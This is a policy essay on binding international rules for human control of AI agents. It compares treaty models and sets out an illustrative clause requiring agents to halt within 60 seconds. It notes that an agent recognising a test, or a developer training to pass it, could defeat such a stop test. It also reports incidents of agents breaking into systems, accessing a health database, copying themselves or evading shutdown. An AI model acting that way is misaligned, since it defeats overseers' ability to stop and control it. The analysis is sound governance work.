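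The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that this research exemption, like the one in the EU's AI Act, covers incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

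By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

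Once the treaty is in force, each party must report on its measures within two years and give an independent national body the power to oversee compliance. If one party thinks another is breaking it, they negotiate. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

### How food standards gained legal force

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to set food standards. For residues of animal drugs in meat, the commission relies on a joint expert committee of the two agencies. The experts estimate how much of a drug a person can safely consume every day for life. They combine this with data on how much meat people eat and propose a maximum residue in micrograms per kilogram. Member governments then decide whether to adopt this limit.

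For three decades, countries could ignore Codex standards. This changed in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded with an agreement on sanitary measures, the rules that countries use to keep food safe. The agreement names Codex as the source of international food standards. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that they are legal. A country may set stricter rules, but it must justify them scientifically, based on a risk assessment. Codex standards remained formally voluntary, but an exporting country could now use them in a legal case against an importing country with stricter rules.

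The first big test concerned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Community had banned imports of this beef since 1989, although the expert committee had judged the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. Codex members rejected the proposed standards in 1991 but adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect. The United States and Canada then brought cases against the ban.

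The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that Europe was entitled to a higher level of protection than Codex offered, but that it had not based its ban on hormone-treated beef on an adequate risk assessment. Europe kept the ban. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. In effect, Europe could keep the ban if it accepted the tariffs, and it did so until the two sides began to settle in 2009 with a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

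When Europe argued that newer studies justified its ban, a WTO panel consulted outside experts, two of whom had taken part in the joint committee's work on the same hormones. That experience made them useful, but it also meant they were judging criticism of their own conclusions. In 2008 the Appellate Body found that appointing them had denied Europe a fair hearing.

### The vote on ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The joint committee assessed it in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended residue limits, but Codex members could not agree to adopt them. In 2011 they also fought over the voting procedure, rejecting a secret ballot on the limits by 68 votes to 59 (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*). The American trade office, USTR, complained that political considerations should not "cloud the decisions" of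 a food safety authority.

The Commission adopted the limits on 5 July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. UN News (2012) reported limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

Governments fought over these limits because they could use them in trade disputes. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada, since it made bans elsewhere easier to challenge. A standard adopted by a narrow majority probably carries as much legal weight as one adopted unanimously. In an earlier case about sardine labelling, the Appellate Body accepted that an international standard counts even without consensus, and Alemanno and Capodieci see good reasons to apply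 this to food safety as well.

The disagreement was partly scientific. The EU's food safety agency had reviewed the drug in 2009 and considered the human evidence, a study of six healthy men, too weak to support a safe daily dose. But countries could vote against the limits without distrusting the science, and the vote did not persuade those that did distrust it. EU ministers deplored the decision in October 2012 and stressed that their ban still applied, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012).

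Ractopamine is an extreme case, since Codex normally adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus. But it suggests that if a trade penalty depended on a sentence in a report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, governments would have much more reason to lobby over who sat on the Panel and what it wrote.

Copying the food system directly could weaken human control of AI. The WTO agreement restricts countries from setting stricter limits than the standard without good scientific reasons, but it doesn't require them to set any limit. If governments gave an AI stop test the same status, a country might have to defend using a harder test but would break no rule by having no test. A treaty on human control would need to make the standard a minimum requirement.

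### Red lines without a drafted text

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, later became the Panel's co-chairs.

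The organisers give examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular one. One example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Another would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them. The organisers consider red lines feasible because they are the minimum that rival states can agree on.

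That is also their main weakness. Governments can agree that nobody should release an uncontrollable agent while disagreeing about which agents are uncontrollable. Negotiators on autonomous weapons spent a decade on a similar problem. A ban on systems that cannot be shut down can't be enforced without a test of whether a system can be shut down. The call leaves the design of that test to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

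The deadline will almost certainly pass without such an agreement. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's formal call to action included a request for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

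### Treaties that would stop frontier training

The most detailed published draft goes far beyond human control of existing systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt the development of AI much smarter than people until developers can build it safely, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects such AI to be catastrophic if developers build it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the main terms:

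- States would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000, would have to move it into a monitored facility.
- An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by unanimity. A technical body would run the inspections and update the definitions.
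- A state accused of a violation would have five days to respond. Penalties could include sanctions and the loss of its chips.
- As a last resort, parties could use cyberattacks or military force against facilities that were developing superintelligence.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, so scientific advice could alter a binding rule within a day. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

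Enforcement would be less effective against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council would have to confirm a violation before ordering penalties, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The other would still have its own intelligence services and could threaten to leave, but leaving requires a year's notice.

The provision on force is also legally doubtful. MIRI cites the UN Charter as a precedent, but the Charter permits force only in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. A treaty between some states cannot remove the Charter's protection against force from a country that never signed the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

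Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. A ban on training would sacrifice a great deal if governments wanted only to make agents stoppable. But if nobody can yet make such systems controllable, as some believe, a duty to control them would amount to a ban anyway.

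### An agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his more specific plan in July for an American-led body that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. Those that did not follow them would lose access to the technology, much as non-members of the ozone treaty lost access to trade in CFCs. But that would give the United States, and presumably American companies, considerable power over everyone else.

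The IAEA itself cannot punish anyone, so powerful states decide what follows its findings. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) recounts how IAEA inspectors found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to a deal that limited Iran's programme, but the United States left the deal in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same limitation. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

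*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. Measurement is one clear difference. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium, but nobody can name a comparable quantity that makes an AI agent uncontrollable. Some of the agency's methods may still be useful, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of them individually.

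The nuclear treaty also requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect the countries that were behind in AI and exempt those that build the most capable models.

### An illustrative clause

A narrower rule could deal only with stopping AI agents. The following text is an illustration, not a proposal by any government or organisation:

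An illustrative treaty article on halting AI agents could apply to every agent that uses a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including agents that a developer uses only internally. Whoever operates the agent would have to be able to halt it, and every process it has started, within 60 seconds of an authorised order. A committee of independent scientists would set the test for this requirement and review it every year, and a new test would take effect after six months unless a third of the parties objected. Each party would have to have an inspectorate, independent of developers, that could run the test without notice, and inspectors from other parties could attend. If an agent failed, the party would have to suspend the agent's use until it passed, and could fine the operator up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Parties would also have to keep off their markets any agent whose home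 state refused inspection.

The threshold in the first paragraph is easy to state but measures the wrong thing, because it covers a large model that sorts holiday photographs and misses a small one that controls part of a power grid. It would also become outdated as training methods improved, as would any fixed limit on operations. A second trigger based on an agent's access, such as permission to run commands on other people's computers, would catch some of the systems the threshold misses, but inspectors would then have to examine how each customer had set up the agent.

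The 60-second limit gives companies a definite target, but an agent that issues ten commands a second could issue 600 more before the deadline. The limit also runs only from the order to stop, so a company that was slow to detect a problem would not breach the clause. Industrial systems that must shut down gradually would need a longer limit. The duty covers only the ability to stop a system, so it would not require human approval of decisions such as bail.

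The test in the third paragraph must specify how many failures are too many. Suppose inspectors give 100 stop orders and fail any agent that ignores one. An agent that ignores one order in 1,000 would fail about 10% of the time, while an agent that ignores one in 100 would pass about 37% of the time. More tests would separate the two better, at greater cost, but would not help if the agent recognised that it was being tested.

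Publishing the test has a similar drawback, because a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it. But companies are entitled to know what the law requires, so the committee could publish the pass mark and keep the scenarios secret, as examiners do.

The committee would also face the same pressure as Codex did. Its decisions could remove a product from the market, so governments would care who sat on it. With 60 parties, 20 could block a stricter test, and countries that hosted developers might look for 20 allies. The Panel could not do this task under its current mandate.

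Inspection by national authorities makes the clause easier to accept but lets a government be lenient with its own companies. Foreign inspectors who only observe might see a rehearsed demonstration. They would also need to know which agents exist, and a developer could leave an internal one off the list.

The penalties would be hardest to apply where they mattered most. If thousands of hospitals used an agent that failed the test, suspending it at once could harm patients, and a regulator might look for reasons to call the failure minor. An intermediate penalty, such as removing the agent's access to outside networks until it passed, would be easier to impose. The excluded developer's government could also challenge the market ban at the WTO as protectionism. An agreed international test would help defend the ban, but the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United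 States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

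## Whether the United States, China and other states would accept binding rules

A treaty on human control would bind an AI company only if the company's home government joined it, and few countries are home to a frontier developer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China, which leaves 10% for all other countries.

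If a treaty on AI copied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds condition, measured in computing power, it could take effect without China but not without the United States, because all other countries together have only 25% of the world's computing power. Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage through their chip industries, but withholding chips from American companies would be a much bigger step for either government than ratifying a treaty.

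### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Governments first discussed the Panel's findings together at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres had told them "do not wait" when the Panel launched its report the week before, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. The meeting's outcome was a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary does not commit governments to anything.

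Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the dialogue, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE lists the summary's recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries, technical capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. The list does not include human control, although human oversight was part of one of the agenda's four themes.

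The consultations beforehand help to explain this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

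### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, two days after the Panel published its brief on loss of control, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it a matter of international security and therefore within the Council's responsibility.

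All five permanent members spoke. The table draws on that account and on Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting:

| Permanent member | Position |
|---|---|
| France | AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, and states should write common rules within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent |
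| China | Countries should cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Human control comes first, but each state should decide on the controls for itself |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" |

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a binding resolution. The American position rules one out for now, and the Russian position probably does too. Russia supports human control in principle, as it does in the talks on autonomous weapons, but an outside inspector would have nothing to check if each state defined its own duty.

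### The American case against global rules

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The administration prefers to spread American standards by exporting American technology. At a Washington summit in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Tanner and colleagues note that 34 other countries joined the United States in signing a statement along those lines.

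In September, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position with that of China's president, Xi Jinping.

The administration has nonetheless shown that it can stop a frontier model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. That month, Trump also signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the scheme is voluntary, that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and that the process for choosing the models is classified.

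### The White House Accord

The main American commitment on safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

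The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

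An external auditor could scrutinize companies that have never let one in. But each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet every deadline with a standard that lets its AI agents take an hour to stop. The deadlines are also voluntary, although the White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

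### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
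- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a rule on human control. It would cover a developer's internal work, where the Hugging Face incident began, and Hugging Face would have been one of the third parties. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and it has one Republican backer. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

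The United States is more likely to pass a law on human control of AI than to join a treaty on it, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. Neither looks likely soon under a president who wants to leave AI as it is.

### China's support for control and for the UN

Chinese leaders talk about human control more readily. During his visit to Washington in September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China also does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

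At home, China is preparing new AI rules. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Officials who want stricter rules can now cite the essay, although it does not set policy.

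China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which sounds more like a development agency than an inspection body.

It is hard to tell how much China would accept in practice, because American opposition means nobody has proposed a binding text to it. A government can safely support a rule it expects a rival to block. Oversight "within a UN framework" could also mean anything from an annual discussion to foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre, and the Chinese statements above do not mention inspectors. A better test would be whether China's new standards apply to models its companies use only internally, and whether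 it lets outsiders see the results.

### Developing countries and the European Union

Developing countries have more reason than most to want rules, because they depend on systems that they can't inspect. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in September's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Yet many developing countries want computing power, data and training first. That doesn't necessarily mean they lack interest in safety, since a country without engineers who can run a stop test would gain little from a treaty right to attend one.

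The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by paying poorer countries' compliance costs. An AI treaty could pay for testing laboratories, which would combine capacity-building and human control in one agreement. However, one of the countries with the most money to contribute rejects such a treaty.

The European Union already has binding rules and would find a similar treaty fairly easy to accept. In Geneva its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That warning also applies to the EU, which had just postponed its own requirement for human oversight. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group to secure supplies of chips and minerals, so it has reasons to avoid an open dispute with Washington over AI.

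### Companies that ask for regulation

Some of the strongest calls for rules come from employees of the companies that the rules would bind. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

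At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

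*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out detailed proposals for American legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

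David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

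The charge is worth taking seriously, since Anthropic would help shape rules that later entrants would have to follow. But a legislature can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely train. Some of the proposals would also restrict the leading companies most. Only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait before using it, and a power to block training would mainly affect companies that were about to train something dangerous.

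Companies also have a legal reason to want the government to act. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, had made an illegal agreement among competitors. If a law required every company to observe the same waiting period, they would not need an agreement among themselves.

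Those who support rules in general may not accept every check. In December, Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's report, and an inspector with legal powers would ask for much more.

### Agreement through the UN

The UN is the only available forum where every country has a seat, and most countries that would have to live with AI agents from elsewhere have no other way to influence the rules. Its next opportunity is in New York in May 2027, when the second Global Dialogue coincides with the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Panel's first full report is due by then and could keep negotiators from having to start by arguing about the facts.

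The process is fragile, though. The Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, and Guterres, who has promoted the Panel more than anyone else, leaves office at the end of 2026. Above all, the United States has not consented to it. The General Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, but a treaty without the United States would leave out three-quarters of the computing power in the Panel's estimate.

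Such a treaty could still affect American companies if its members refused to buy models that failed a control test. The threat would be credible only if the members could manage without those models. A hospital system that already relied on an American agent would find it hard to switch, and the main alternatives would come from China. A smaller group with a large market, such as the EU and a few partners, might be more willing to carry out the threat than 150 countries with very different needs.

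### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 90% of the computing power in the Panel's estimate. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

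Before those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). His words are close to Guterres's, even though the US government rejects Guterres's forum. Washington seems to object less to human control than to letting an international body define and supervise it.

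Some experts think exchanges of best practices should remain non-binding. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for modest technical talks rather than an arms-control deal. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Such talks could produce useful results quickly, because engineers can compare ways of containing an agent without settling the trade war, but neither side would have to act on what it learned.

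Each state would have to overcome its fear of being the only one to keep a binding agreement. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their research. If only American companies had to wait, they could lose between a third and all of the three-to-six-month lead that DeepSeek estimated in April. The harm might be smaller, because they could still sell the model in the meantime. But an American president would want proof that Chinese companies were waiting too, and it would be hard to tell from chip registers and power meters which models researchers are using.

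The incident channel is a more realistic place to begin, but in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold for alerts, each government can decide for itself that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report.

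The Panel could suggest criteria for a threshold, such as whether an agent has broken into another organisation's systems, copied itself or evaded an attempt to stop it. It has two American and two Chinese members, so criteria that all 40 members accept might be easier for both governments to adopt than a proposal from either of them. Bengio and Altman both asked the Security Council for a common approach to incidents, but a channel between the two governments would leave out every other country. Australia would be excluded, for example, although its prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

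### National laws with shared tests

Countries could also pass their own laws and gradually adopt the same technical tests. This would suit the American position better than a treaty because no state would have to accept an international authority. The EU's law is already in force, China is writing standards, and the bills in Congress would give the United States a regulator with powers partly like the European Commission's. The American shutdown in June showed that one government's decision about its own companies can take effect everywhere at once.

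Companies would have a reason to support common tests. If the EU, China and the United States each measured shutdown time differently, a developer might have to run three sets of tests and could pass two but fail the third. With a shared method, the developer could test once, even if each set a different pass mark.

Some of the technical groundwork exists. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models. In July, a Chinese research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. But secrecy could keep these efforts separate, because other countries can't copy the American criteria for selecting frontier models for early access if those criteria are classified.

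The Panel could contribute most here, because regulators could use its work without negotiating over it. It plans a thematic brief on how well governance instruments work. The brief could compare how each country defines a stop, what failure rate it accepts and whether anyone has repeated its tests. A regulator whose test ranked below another country's would have reason to improve it.

This approach is the most likely to produce a binding rule in the next few years, but it would leave gaps. Nothing requires the three laws to converge, and a new government could repeal its country's law. A country that wanted to attract developers could offer weaker rules. Each regulator would have to trust the others' test results unless the countries agreed to let foreign inspectors watch the tests. That agreement would require at least a small treaty.
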